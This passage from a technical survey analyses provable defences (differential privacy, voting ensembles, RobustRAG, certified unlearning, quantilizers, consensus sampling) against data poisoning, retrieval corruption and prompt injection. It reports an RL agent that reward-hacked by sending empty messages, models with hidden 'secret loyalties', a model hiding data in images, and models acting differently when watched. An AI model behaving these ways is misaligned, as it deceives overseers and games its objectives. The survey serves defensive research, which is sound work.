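Each added record weakens the bound. At ε = 0.1, one record can reduce the attacker's loss, which the attacker wants to minimize, by at most 10%. Ten records can reduce it by up to 63%, and fifty by more than 99%. At ε = 2, a single record can reduce it by up to 86%. When δ is above zero, a finite number of records may be enough for the attack to succeed completely. VaultGemma, apparently still the largest language model trained from scratch with this guarantee, has little protection against a determined attacker, because its bound no longer limits the attack after thirteen planted sequences.

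Actual attacks may achieve less than the bound allows. When Ma and colleagues attacked two standard private methods for training simple models, they needed to poison many records, and a gap remained between their results and the theoretical limit. They could not tell how much of the gap existed because their attacks were weak.

### Voting among separately trained models

A different defence divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each and lets the models vote on every output. A planted record lies in only one part, so it can corrupt only one vote. A corrupted model can take one vote from the leader and give it to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. If V₁ and V₂ are the two highest vote counts, the result is therefore safe against k changed records whenever

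V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1.

For example, if the vote is 400 to 100, changing up to 149 records cannot change the result, whereas the guarantee from differential privacy weakens with the first changed record. But the number of changes a vote can withstand depends on the prompt, and it is almost zero when the vote is close. The differential privacy guarantee applies however the finished model is used.

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, extend voting from classifiers to generated text. They point out that many changes to a text do not matter, so they also calculate how many records an attacker must change to produce one particular harmful output. Suppose ten models vote on the next token, with six votes for "clean", four for "wipe" and none for "burn". Changing one vote can produce a tie between "clean" and "wipe", so "clean" is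 not guaranteed to win if an attacker corrupts even one model. For "burn" to win, the attacker must corrupt four models, because "burn" has to overtake both other tokens.

For their largest vote, Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned 500 copies of a one-billion-parameter model, each on 100 examples of tool calls. For the median test request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 of the 50,000 examples to make the system choose a different valid tool call. The vote was correct 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. Running all 500 copies in turn on one chip took 150 seconds per request instead of 0.3. Using more chips can shorten the wait, but the total computation stays the same.

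The guarantee covers only the fine-tuning examples. All 500 copies start from the same pretrained model, so text planted in the pretraining data could corrupt every copy's vote.

The largest model in the study had four billion parameters, and 20 copies of it were trained on examples of which replies people prefer. Under the best method, an average of eight tokens at the start of each reply were guaranteed to stay the same if the attacker changed one example. With nine changed examples, the average fell to 1.3 tokens. Voting also helped against an actual attack that poisoned 10% of the examples, far more than the certificates cover. The attack succeeded up to 49% of the time on single models and less than 6% of the time on the ensembles.

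### Corrupted documents in a prompt

Many applications search a collection of documents and put the most relevant passages into the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). An attacker can then influence the answer by altering those passages, without touching the model. Fasolino (2026, *In RAG We Trust?*) edited the evidence supplied to a fact-checking system built on Llama 3.1 8B. The system was fooled in 0.4% of runs with no corrupted passages, 35.7% with one, 54.0% with two and 72.0% with three.

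Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, apply voting to the retrieved passages. Their system, RobustRAG, has the model answer separately from each passage, or small group of passages, and then combines the answers. Suppose a search returns ten passages and the attacker can inject one, which pushes out the lowest-ranked. The model's answers from the other nine stay the same. On a multiple-choice question, the injected passage cannot change the result if the leading answer is at least two votes ahead among those nine.

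Free text is harder to combine, because "Everest" and "The highest mountain is Mount Everest" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer, keeps those that appear in enough answers, and prompts the model to answer again using only these keywords. If a keyword must appear in three answers, a single malicious passage cannot introduce "Fuji", but it can push a keyword that already appears in two answers over the threshold. To certify a question, the program tries every combination of these borderline keywords and takes the worst resulting answer. If there are more than about fifteen borderline keywords, it does not certify the question.

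On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, slightly more than the 69% for ordinary retrieval. It was guaranteed to answer at least 38% correctly under attack, while ordinary retrieval had no guarantee. Most tests allowed one malicious passage in ten, and the models included GPT-3.5 and two open models with seven billion parameters. RobustRAG reduced the success rate of two known attacks from over 90% to about 10%, so the guaranteed figure is pessimistic.

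These certificates require passages known to be clean and a reference answer to score against. They therefore measure how well the system would withstand attacks on a set of test questions, and users cannot use them to check whether a particular live answer is safe. No method can help when malicious passages outnumber useful ones, unless it uses other evidence that particular sources are trustworthy.

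*PRA-RAG* (2026) draws several overlapping sets of three passages and combines their numerical representations instead of keywords. Its experiments include newer commercial models, such as GPT-5 mini, but the default attack still corrupts only one passage in eight.

### Differential privacy for the text in a prompt

Training with differential privacy does not protect a medical record that somebody pastes into a prompt. *DP-Fusion* (Thareja, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) limits the influence of such text while the model is generating its output. The program first marks the sensitive words. For each new token, it runs the model once with those words and once with placeholders in their place. It then blends the two sets of probabilities, giving the first as much weight as it can without the blend moving too far from the second, and draws the token from the blend.

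Suppose the model gives a patient's name a 90% probability of being the next token if it can see the name and 1% if it cannot. With one group of sensitive words and the loosest limit in the main experiments, the blend gives the name a probability of about 4%.

These small allowances add up over a long text. For paraphrases of court judgments of up to 900 tokens, Thareja and colleagues report ε between 16 and 66. Even at ε = 16, the probability of a text can change by a factor of nearly nine million, so the formal guarantee is very weak. In practice, the paraphrases revealed much less than this bound allows. An attacker choosing the hidden details from five options was right 63% of the time with an unprotected paraphrase and 26–29% of the time with DP-Fusion, compared with 20% for guessing. But removing the sensitive words gave a similar result, 28%. A language model judging which paraphrases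 kept more information preferred DP-Fusion to removal in 56% of comparisons at the loosest privacy setting, so the gain was small.

The experiments used a model with seven billion parameters. Generating each token requires one run of the model for every group of sensitive words, plus one run without any of them. The guarantee covers only the words that the program marks, and an off-the-shelf tool for finding personal details missed 3.9% of them. Unmarked words can also reveal personal details. For example, a pronoun can reveal a person's sex.

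The same method can limit prompt injection if each retrieved passage counts as a group. Integrity labels would mark the whole reply as untrusted once the model read such a passage. DP-Fusion instead lets the passage shift each token's probability only slightly. In a test with one poisoned passage, attacks succeeded at least 90% of the time without a defence and never succeeded with DP-Fusion at the three reported settings.

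When the private data consist of many similar examples, a program can average over them instead of comparing two runs. *Privacy Preserving In-Context-Learning Framework for Large Language Models* (2025) describes running the model on s private prompts in parallel, clipping the next-token scores from each prompt, and averaging them. If c is the clipping limit, one prompt can change any averaged score by at most c/s. Very long inputs remain a problem for all these methods. *DP-MIND* (2026) notes that existing work does not systematically address private inference over contexts of a million tokens.

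### Deletion requests

European privacy law gives people a right to have their data erased, but deleting a file does not remove its influence from a model that has already trained on it. Machine unlearning tries to remove that influence. Let U be the updated model and R a model trained from scratch without the deleted records. Unlearning is certified at (ε, δ) if, for every set S of possible models,

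Pr[U ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R ∈ S] + δ,

and the same holds with U and R swapped. A differentially private model meets this definition for one record without any update, because it is already close to a model that never had the record. Google could ignore a request to delete one sequence from VaultGemma and still satisfy the definition at ε = 2. For an ordinary model, the developer has to do something when the request arrives.

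Retraining from scratch achieves ε = 0 and δ = 0 but requires the compute of a full training run. A method called SISA reduces this compute by training separate models on separate parts of the data, as in the voting defence, so that each deletion requires retraining only one of them. Wicker, Sosnin and colleagues (2024), in *Certification for Differentially Private Prediction in Gradient-Based Training*, point out that many simultaneous requests could take every model offline for retraining. With 100 models and requests spread at random, this would take about 500 requests on average. They suggest continuing to use a model for any prediction that provably would not change if up to k of its training records were removed.

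*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) avoids retraining from scratch. Its method scales down the model's parameter vector so that its norm is at most C, then continues training on the remaining data with clipped gradients and added noise. These steps never use the deleted data, and the noise makes it progressively harder to tell whether the starting model had trained on them. Earlier certified methods required a smooth or otherwise well-behaved loss function, which most neural networks do not have, but this proof does not. It shows that the resulting model is close to a retrained model that has gone through the same noisy steps, which may be less accurate than an ordinary retrained model.

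The noise makes the method hard to apply to large models. With ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁵, 10,000 steps and an example learning rate from Koloskova and colleagues, their basic formula requires adding noise with a standard deviation of about 0.2C to every parameter at every step, where C is the maximum length of the parameter vector at the start. For a billion parameters, the noise vector in one step is about 6,400 times as long as that maximum. The developer can then restore the model's performance with ordinary training on the remaining data, which keeps the guarantee because it is post-processing. But if the noise has erased most of what the model knew, this training may take nearly as much computation as retraining from scratch.

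*Unlearning at Scale* (2025) addresses exact deletion in language models with billions of parameters, but Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, say exact unlearning is rarely attainable for large models. They argue that most methods called unlearning for language models give no such guarantee, because they only train the model to refuse or avoid certain answers. Rephrasing the question, translating it or fine-tuning the model slightly can often recover the supposedly forgotten information.

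Yoon and colleagues give the example of a model trained on mathematical solutions that its developer had no right to use. If the model later refuses the questions in that dataset, it may pass a test of forgetting while keeping the general skill it gained from the solutions. A model retrained without them might lack that skill or might have learned it elsewhere, so only a comparison with that model can show whether the solutions' influence has been removed. Certified unlearning does not apply to a request to make a model "forget" how to build bombs, because the request concerns a meaning property. No list of records defines it, and somebody has to decide which chemistry the model may still explain.

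### What may change and what the proofs limit

| Method | What changes | How much change | What has a proved limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in an image classifier | The image | Any alteration up to a chosen size | Whether the winning label can change |
| Erase-and-check | The prompt | Up to d added tokens | Whether a prompt the filter already flags can get through |
| Differentially private training | The training data | k records, with a weaker limit for each one | How far the attacker's average cost can fall |
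| Voting among models | The training or fine-tuning data | k records, depending on the lead in the vote | Whether a given output can change, or a given harmful one can win |
| RobustRAG | The retrieved passages | A few passages, usually one in ten | The lowest quality of the answer to a test question |
| DP-Fusion | Marked words in the prompt | One group, present or absent | The change in the probability of any reply |
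| Certified unlearning | The training data | The records named in the request | The difference from a model trained without them |

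## Limiting departure from a trusted model: copyright protection, quantilizers and consensus sampling

Certified unlearning compares an updated model with one retrained without the deleted records. Other guarantees compare a system with a model or policy chosen because someone trusts its behaviour. The probabilities that this trusted model or policy assigns to its possible outputs are called the *reference distribution*. The guarantee limits how much more likely the system can make any output than it is under the reference distribution.

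### The shared inequality

Let T(y) be the probability that the trusted model gives to output y on some prompt, and P(y) the probability that the new system gives it. Suppose that, for some number M,

P(y) ≤ M · T(y) for every output y.

Adding this up over all the outputs in any set B gives

P(B) ≤ M · T(B).

If the trusted model produces something in B once in a billion replies and M is 100, the new system does so at most once in ten million. By the same argument, if every output has a cost of zero or more, the system's average cost is at most M times the trusted model's.

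The inequality holds for every set B at once, so we can prove it without defining "bad". But to rely on it for safety, we need a reason to believe that T(B) is small on the prompt in question. If a jailbreak makes the trusted model give a harmful reply half the time, the bound for M = 100 is 5,000%, which doesn't limit the probability of harm.

The factor M applies to each reply separately. If a harm requires a particular combination of replies, the factors multiply, so with M = 100, a combination of five replies can be up to ten billion times as likely as under the trusted model.

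### Combining two models to prevent copying

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) applied this idea to copyright in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*. In the United States, someone who sues for infringement must show that the defendant had access to the protected work and produced something substantially similar. For each protected work C, Vyas and colleagues choose a safe model that never had access to C. A model is *k-near access-free* if, for every protected work C and every prompt, the probability that it produces any given output is at most 2^k times the probability under the safe model for C. This is the shared inequality with M = 2^k.

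The safe model might still reproduce C by chance, but this is normally very unlikely if C is a long text. If the prompt contains C and asks the model to repeat it, however, the safe model will copy it, so the definition allows the protected model to do the same. Vyas and colleagues consider this reasonable and compare it to pasting a text into a word processor.

Their main algorithm assumes that each protected work appears in only one training record. It splits the data into two halves and trains a model on each, so at least one of the two models has never seen any given work. For each possible output, the algorithm takes the smaller of the two models' probabilities. These add up to some number Z, usually below 1, so it divides them all by Z:

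P(y) = min{A(y), B(y)} / Z.

P(y) is the smaller of A(y) and B(y) divided by Z, so it is at most A(y)/Z and at most B(y)/Z. The bound therefore holds with M = 1/Z, whichever model is safe for a given work.

Suppose that model A has memorised a protected line and produces it with probability 0.9, while model B has never seen it and produces it with probability 0.001. If the two models divide the remaining probability among other outputs in the same proportions, the result is:

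| Output | Model A | Model B | Smaller value | After dividing by Z = 0.101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The protected line | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0099 |
| Everything else | 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.1 | 0.9901 |

The line's probability falls from 90% to about 1%. That is 9.9 times its probability under model B, exactly what the bound allows.

Unlike differential privacy, near access-freeness needs no added noise and places no limit on what the parameters contain. A model could store its whole training set and still qualify, as long as its outputs stay close to those of the safe models. The definition limits how much more likely an output can become, but not how much less likely.

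Vyas and colleagues tested the algorithm on language models with 125 million and 350 million parameters, applying it one token at a time. Quality did not drop, and the larger model's loss fell slightly, from 3.20 to 3.16, perhaps because combining two models averages out some of their errors. The average k was 0.23 bits per token, while each token had about 3.2 bits of uncertainty. If these averages held throughout a 100-token passage, M would be about seven million, but the safe model's probability of producing that exact passage would be around 10⁻⁹⁷. Vyas and colleagues call this kind of calculation crude, since real passages can be far more predictable than average.

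They also trained an image generator on a standard collection of small pictures plus many copies of two extra images, which stood in for protected works. A variant of the algorithm draws an output from the full model and rejects it if its probability under that model is too far above its probability under either safe model. It rejected 3.5% of outputs, and none of 2,000 images from the resulting generator matched either of the extra images.

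### Copying from a description, or one bit at a time

Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proved that near access-free models can still reproduce their training data word for word. One of the proofs uses a prompt that contains only a work's ideas, which copyright does not protect. Such a prompt could be a plain description of a children's book's plot and style.

Suppose the training procedure also indexes its training works by their ideas. The model trained on the half that contains the book returns its full text whenever a prompt describes the book's ideas. The other model was not trained on the book but gives every possible text a nonzero probability, say 10⁻⁵⁰ for the book. For such a prompt, the smaller of the two probabilities is zero for every text except the book. Dividing by Z raises the book's probability from 10⁻⁵⁰ to 1, so the combined model always copies the book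 when given that prompt.

This does not contradict the theorem of Vyas and colleagues, because M is 10⁵⁰ on this prompt, which makes the bound vacuous. The k that their main algorithm guarantees depends on the prompt and is small only where the two models largely agree.

A small k on every prompt would not be enough either. For example, a safe model might answer every prompt with a fair coin toss, 0 or 1, while another model answers prompt 1 with the first bit of its training data, prompt 2 with the second bit, and so on. The second model gives the correct bit a probability of 1 where the safe model gives 1/2, so M is only 2. Yet a user can copy the whole training set one bit at a time, as in the attack on filters that allow only "yes" or "no". Cohen shows that the attack works for any k above zero, because the model can bias its coin slightly toward the correct bit and the user can repeat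 each prompt enough times to detect the bias.

Both models are artificial, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still give useful protection in many natural settings. But Cohen also discusses some evidence of a practical weakness, from an attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi on an image generator protected by a version of the rejection method. This version accepted a fixed share of outputs instead of applying a fixed limit k, so the original theorem does not strictly cover it. The attacker repeated a prompt and kept the output closest to a target image. With the image's original caption as the prompt, the success rate rose from 0.40% for a single try to 13.64%. With prompts optimised for the attack, it rose from 8.52% to 77.36%.

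### The clean-room definition

Cohen proposes a definition that covers everything a user does with a model, including any number of prompts. It is named after clean-room design, in which engineers build a compatible product from a description of what the original does, without seeing the original. The definition compares the real world with an imaginary one where the developer removed a protected work, and everything derived from it, before training.

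A user is β-blameless if, in this imaginary world, their finished work has a probability of at most β of being substantially similar to the removed work or to any other protected work absent from the training data. A training procedure is (κ, β)-clean if, in the real world, every β-blameless user has a probability of at most κ of copying any protected work. The guarantee does not cover users who paste in a protected text and ask for a copy, since they would have copied it in the imaginary world too.

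Differentially private training meets this definition if the dataset is "golden", which means that at most one training item derives from any protected work. Removing a work then changes at most one record. The user's whole session is post-processing of the trained model, so the privacy bound covers it however many prompts it contains. If the training data derive from N protected works, adding up the risk for each of them gives

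κ = (e^ε · N + 1)β + Nδ.

With ε = 5, N = 200,000 and a negligible δ, a user who accepts a 10% risk of copying needs a β of about 3 × 10⁻⁹. The paper gives 10⁻⁶ for this case, which is about 300 times more than its formula allows. Cohen guesses that a conscientious user could achieve a β of 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹, but nobody, including the user, can check this.

Cohen considers it feasible to build a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items, but hopeless to build one large enough to pretrain a general-purpose model. The theorem is therefore more relevant to fine-tuning, although it does not cover anything the original model memorised.

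### Where copyright law and influence come apart

*Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues, 2023) argues that limits on a work's influence on a model do not match what copyright law forbids. The law lets authors draw heavily on works whose copyright has expired, and on the facts, ideas and methods in protected works. It also permits some use of protected expression, for example in parody. A model that hardly depends on any one work may therefore avoid outputs that are legal.

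Such a model may also produce illegal outputs. Andy Warhol made a series of portraits of the musician Prince from a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. Suppose a developer trains a model on Warhol's portraits but not on the photograph. Elkin-Koren and colleagues point out that the model's output could still infringe Goldsmith's copyright, because the portraits contain her protected expression.

Choosing more permissive safe models does not easily solve the first problem. If the safe model for a song was trained on that song, it can write a legal parody of it. But the safe models for other works may not have been trained on the song and would then give the parody a very low probability. The final model has to stay close to all of the safe models, so it would suppress the parody.

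Cohen agrees that nobody can reduce copyright to a formula but says the research doesn't try to. Its aim is to find a condition sufficient to prevent infringement. That condition can be stricter than the law, at the loss of some legal outputs, but it can't be more lenient. This answers the objection about parody well, as long as courts do not use the condition to decide who has infringed.

Cohen answers the Warhol example with the golden dataset, which could not contain several portraits derived from the same photograph. But somebody has to decide which images derive from which, and that requires legal and artistic judgement. The proof can do without a definition of substantial similarity only because people make a related decision when they prepare the data.

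Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann also object that a defendant cannot escape liability by showing that they would have copied the work from somewhere else. Cohen accepts this too. Any protection these methods offer comes from making similar outputs unlikely, not from a new legal defence.

### Quantilizers

Copyright protection addresses the danger that a model reproduces something it has seen. Programs that search for the action with the highest score pose a different danger, because the score may leave out something important. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of a program that has to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. The page announces a proposal by Jessica Taylor, then a MIRI researcher, for a safer kind of program called a *quantilizer*.

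A quantilizer starts from a base distribution D of actions, such as the trades that human professionals make. *When to use quantilization* defines a q-quantilizer as one that ranks these actions by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1%, it imitates the best-scoring 1% of human trades.

The top fraction has a total probability of q under D. Picking from it at random therefore divides each action's probability by q and gives all other actions a probability of zero. If Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability of action a,

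Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q for every action a.

This is the shared inequality with M = 1/q. Let c(a) be the hidden cost of an action, which may be zero but not negative. Then

average cost under Q = Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a) · c(a) = (average cost under D) / q.

Suppose one in 100,000 human trades would cause a crash, and these trades are also the most profitable. A program that maximises profit would choose one of them every time. A quantilizer with q = 1% would do so once in a thousand decisions. If the crashes were spread evenly over good and bad trades, its risk would be no higher than a human trader's, but the proof does not rely on that.

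No policy within this cap has a higher expected score than the quantilizer, because the quantilizer gives the highest-scoring action as much probability as the cap permits, then does the same for the next highest, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

The bound is useful only if the base distribution causes little harm on average. If human traders cause enormous losses on average because of a rare catastrophe, a limit of 100 times that average gives no useful protection. According to *When to use quantilization*, the method relies on the assumption that people may forget to include some possible failures in the score but do not often commit those failures themselves.

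The base distribution also limits how capable a quantilizer can be. At q = 25%, it picks from the top-scoring quarter of what people already do. A very effective strategy that nobody would try has a base probability near zero, so the quantilizer will rarely choose it either. Lowering q selects for higher scores but weakens the bound in the same proportion.

A quantilizer can completely drop a common good habit if the score doesn't measure its benefit. Suppose that traders carry out a safety check 99% of the time, and that the check slightly lowers the score. Skipping it has a base probability of 1%, so a quantilizer with q = 1% can skip it every time without breaking the bound, which only limits how much more common a bad action can become.

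Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee, just as repeated prompts do. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions, under the assumption that the costs are independent, and gives an algorithm that finds the policy in reasonable computing time.

### Average closeness is weaker than a cap

Developers already keep language models close to a base model, but they measure closeness differently. After a model has learned to predict text, they often train it further by reinforcement learning, which makes replies with high rewards more likely. To stop the model from drifting too far, they subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the model's *KL divergence* from the base model. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of P(y)/T(y) over the new model's replies.

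*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the optimal policy under such a penalty. This policy multiplies each reply's base probability by e^(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the shared inequality holds with M = e^(1/β). M is about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and grows very fast as the penalty weakens. This bound assumes that training finds the exact optimum.

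A limit on the KL divergence alone gives no useful M. If the base model gives a disastrous reply one time in a billion, a new model could give it 10% of the time, leave the proportions of all other replies unchanged, and have a KL divergence of only 1.75 (using natural logarithms). Capping the ratio of new to base probability at e^1.75 for every reply would keep the probability of the disastrous reply below six in a billion.

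Other measures of average closeness can be worse than KL divergence. *Total variation distance* measures how much probability has moved in total, so a 1% limit lets a system take, 1% of the time, an action that the trusted model would never take. A finite KL divergence at least rules out such actions.

### When the trusted model only imitates

People usually trust certain human behaviour rather than the base model, which is an imperfect imitation of it. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why this matters. (The lead author is Michael Cohen, not Aloni Cohen of the clean-room definition.) Suppose that humans would never take some action, but the imitator has seen too few similar situations to rule it out and gives it a probability of one in a thousand. With M = 100, a system that stays close to the imitator may take the action 10% of the time.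 The system's KL divergence from the humans is then infinite, although the imitator is close to both.

Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator whose predictions combine every computable hypothesis about how the humans behave, with more weight on shorter programs. For any such hypothesis, another makes the same predictions until a new kind of event happens and then switches to maximising the reward. If describing the event and the switch takes 20 extra bits, the second hypothesis starts with about a millionth of the weight of the first. No data from before the event can separate the two, so their relative weights stay the same however much the imitator has learned. A reward-seeking agent can wait for the event and then act on the second hypothesis, which adds about 20 bits to its KL divergence from the imitator.

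More training data helps only because more of the simple events have already occurred in it, so the next new event takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of the shortest description of a new event eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

They also tested whether something similar happens in a real language model. An agent based on Mixtral played a teacher in a text conversation and earned a reward when the student's replies sounded positive. They capped the agent's total KL divergence from the base model at 10 or 20 per conversation. The agent learned to send empty messages, which the student tended to answer with empty replies. The scoring program rated these replies as neutral, which earned the agent half the maximum reward every time.

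The agent used most of its allowance in the first few turns. Once the conversation contained several empty messages, the base model predicted more of them, so sending them used almost none of the remaining allowance. Empty messages were at least as frequent in longer conversations with the same allowance. When another language model compared transcripts, it chose the base model's over the agent's 85% of the time with the smaller allowance and 89% with the larger.

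Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 (about e^10) has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply. The agent was therefore probably much further from human teachers than from the model that imitates them. The experiment supports only part of the theory, because the agent was too weak to find the elaborate strategies the theorem describes.

Their remedy is a *pessimistic* imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible hypothesis gives it. If one of those hypotheses describes the humans correctly, any action the humans would never take gets a probability of zero. The probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a human for help with a probability equal to the shortfall. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator for a large model.

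### Consensus sampling

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, also use the lowest probabilities, but from several real models. Their method assumes that at least s out of k models are safe, without knowing which ones. It then works as follows:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw a reply y from it.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k models gives to y.
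3. Accept y with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest values divided by the average of all k values.
4. If y fails, start again. After R failed attempts, give no answer.

Suppose two of three models are safe. If the three models assign probabilities of 0.010, 0.011 and 0.012 to a reply, the method accepts it about 95% of the time. If a malicious model assigns a probability of 0.1 to a program with a hidden flaw, and the other two assign it one in a billion, the method accepts the program about three times in a hundred million.

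The probability of drawing y in one attempt is the average of all k values. Multiplying by the acceptance probability gives the average of the s smallest, which cannot exceed the average over the s safe models. With R attempts, the probability of giving reply y is therefore at most R times the safe models' average. This is the shared inequality with M = R and the average of the safe models as the reference distribution, and it holds without the system having to identify which models are safe.

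With two models and s = 1, consensus sampling becomes the copyright algorithm with a limit on the number of attempts. The limit prevents the failure in Cohen's children's book example, where the original algorithm always copies the book. The two models agree on almost nothing in that example, so consensus sampling would almost certainly give no answer.

How often the method gives no answer depends on how much the models overlap. The overlap of two models is the sum, over every possible reply, of the smaller of their two probabilities. If two of three models are safe and overlap by 0.2, the chance of no answer after R attempts is at most 0.9^R. That is 35% for ten attempts and 0.5% for fifty, but with fifty attempts the risk can be up to fifty times the safe models' average. Kalai and colleagues prove that, in the worst case over which models are safe, no other method can reduce either the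 risk or the chance of no answer without increasing the other.

The method can also limit harms that inspection cannot find. A model can hide a message in an ordinary-looking picture so well that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test of the picture can reveal it. But the other models are unlikely to produce that particular picture. The method compares probabilities instead of looking for hidden content, so the cryptographic results against filters do not apply.

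Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling with three image sources, one of which hid a made-up credit card number in every picture. Choosing a source at random would give an unsafe picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling gave none in 30 trials at any setting, and the share of trials without an answer fell from 37% with one attempt to zero with four. The test was easy because the two safe sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, and the unsafe source gave its own pictures a probability of 1, which made them stand out.

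A malicious model can still partly control which acceptable reply comes out. This leaks at most log₂(R + 1) bits per reply, where R is the number of attempts, so three attempts leak at most two bits. The hidden card number in the experiment took 67 bits, so after 34 replies the bound no longer rules out a complete leak.

The method assumes that at least s of the k models are safe for the prompt in question, and it does not make any of them safe. This assumption is more plausible for backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model during training, because the attacker would have to plant the same one in more than k − s models. It is less plausible for jailbreaks, since some work on many different models. Developers can reduce the risk of shared faults by training the models in different ways, but this also tends to reduce the models' overlap.

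Low overlap is the main practical obstacle. Even two harmless models may give the same long reply very different probabilities, because small differences in their preferences for wording and punctuation add up. The method would then rarely answer. Kalai and colleagues expect more overlap where the form of the answer is tightly constrained, as with yes-or-no decisions or chemical formulas. For longer text, they suggest having a small, less capable model, which is unlikely to hide anything, write the reply using short hints from the large models.

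## Safety properties that depend on what the output means

Suppose a program ignores its inputs and always prints the same instructions for making a poison. Changing a training record, a password or a web page does not change the output, so the program is differentially private with ε = 0 and δ = 0, satisfies noninterference, and cannot be corrupted by planted training data. It is still dangerous, and neither guarantee rules it out, because the instructions are in the program's code, which neither guarantee treats as an input.

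A pocket calculator is the opposite case, a harmless system whose output depends on every digit of its input. Typing 2 + 3 instead of 2 + 2 raises the probability of "5" from zero to one, and no finite ε allows that change unless δ is 1. A limit on influence is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a system to be harmless.

However, a limit on influence can show that the actual run is safe if a comparison run is safe, such as one without a suspect record, just as it can for a new system compared with a trusted model. If the comparison run almost never causes harm and ε and δ are small, the actual run almost never causes harm either. The poison program prints the instructions in the comparison run too, so the bound doesn't rule out harm in the actual run.

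### Three questions to ask of a safety property

Three questions help to decide whether a limit on influence can secure a given property:

1. Can somebody name the source of the danger without reading its content?
2. Can the property be stated by comparing two runs?
3. Is the comparison run itself acceptable?

| Desired property | Source named without reading it? | Stated by comparing two runs? | Comparison run acceptable? |
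|---|---|---|---|
| A training record does not leak | Yes, the record | Yes, training with and without it | Yes, unless other records reveal the same facts |
| An injected web page cannot choose an agent's actions | Yes, all outside text | Yes, the same request with a different page | Yes, if the user's request is harmless |
| A few planted pages cannot corrupt a model | Yes, any k pages | Yes, training with and without them | Only if the clean model is safe |
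| A model does not copy a protected work | Yes, once somebody lists everything derived from it | Yes, training with and without the work | Yes, that model never saw the work |
| A model does not pick up another model's hidden traits | Yes, the other model's output | Yes, training with and without it | Only if the model is safe without that output |
| An agent pays only genuine bills | No, a forged bill can arrive the same way | No, the payment should depend on the bill | – |
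| Similar applicants get similar decisions | No, somebody must decide which differences matter | Yes, one applicant against another | Not always, both decisions may be bad |
| Private facts stay in the setting where people shared them | Only in part | Only in part | Depends on the setting |
| Answers are true | No | No | Not always, both answers may be false |
| A model refuses dangerous requests | No, the danger is in what the user asks for | No | Not always, it may also give dangerous help |
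| A model does not deceive its users | No, if its goals came from training as a whole | Only against a model without that training | No, that model is useless |

Truthfulness fails every part of the test. A model can be consistent and still wrong, for example if it names Sydney as Australia's capital however the user phrases the question. The study of VaultGemma's invented facts suggests that limiting influence can even make answers less accurate.

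Whether information-flow control can block dangerous requests depends on how the knowledge is stored. If a laboratory keeps its pathogen data in one labelled database, information-flow control can stop an agent from passing anything derived from that database to people without clearance, and nobody has to judge whether a particular sentence is dangerous. If the same knowledge is spread across thousands of textbooks and articles in the training data, no label identifies it, and a developer who wants to remove it has to read the documents or train a filter to do so.

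Deception is even harder to address. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley et al., 2026) describes models with "secret loyalties", which behave well except when they can subtly promote a particular person's or government's agenda. Differential privacy could limit the effect of a single planted document if that were the source of such a goal. But if the goal came from training as a whole, the relevant comparison would be between training with all the data and training with none of it, and group privacy gives no useful bound for a change that large.

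A developer could instead require a model to behave the same way whether or not anyone is watching. This is a relational property because it compares a watched run with an unwatched one, and the watched run may well be acceptable. If a single labelled flag were the only sign of observation, a program could withhold it. But the wording of a task or an implausible file name may also reveal that the model is being watched, and nobody can label every such clue in advance. A model that deceives people whether or not it is watched would also meet the requirement.

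### Harm as information gained by an attacker

One way to make limits on dangerous knowledge provable is to measure what an attacker learns, instead of judging each reply separately. Filters that judge replies one at a time can miss a harmful request that a user has split into innocent parts. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines an *inferential adversary*, an attacker who succeeds by becoming more confident of the answer to a harmful question, even if no single reply is objectionable.

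Let p be the probability that the attacker gives to a forbidden answer before talking to the model, and p′ the probability afterwards. The leakage is

p′ · log(p′ / p),

added up over all the forbidden answers. With natural logarithms, a rise from 25% to 90% counts as a leakage of about 1.15. The factor p′ in front makes near-certainty count for more. A rise from 10% to 90% and a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% have the same ratio, but the first counts a hundred times as much.

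A defence is a (k, ε)-information censorship mechanism if the average leakage over k questions is at most ε, for the worst set of questions and the worst attacker in a stated collection. Glukhov and colleagues prove that if one question leaks at most ε, then k questions leak at most kε plus a term for how much the replies depend on one another. That term is zero if, for example, the replies are independent given what the attacker already believes. The theorem covers questions fixed in advance, whereas composition in differential privacy also covers an attacker who chooses each question after reading the previous reply.

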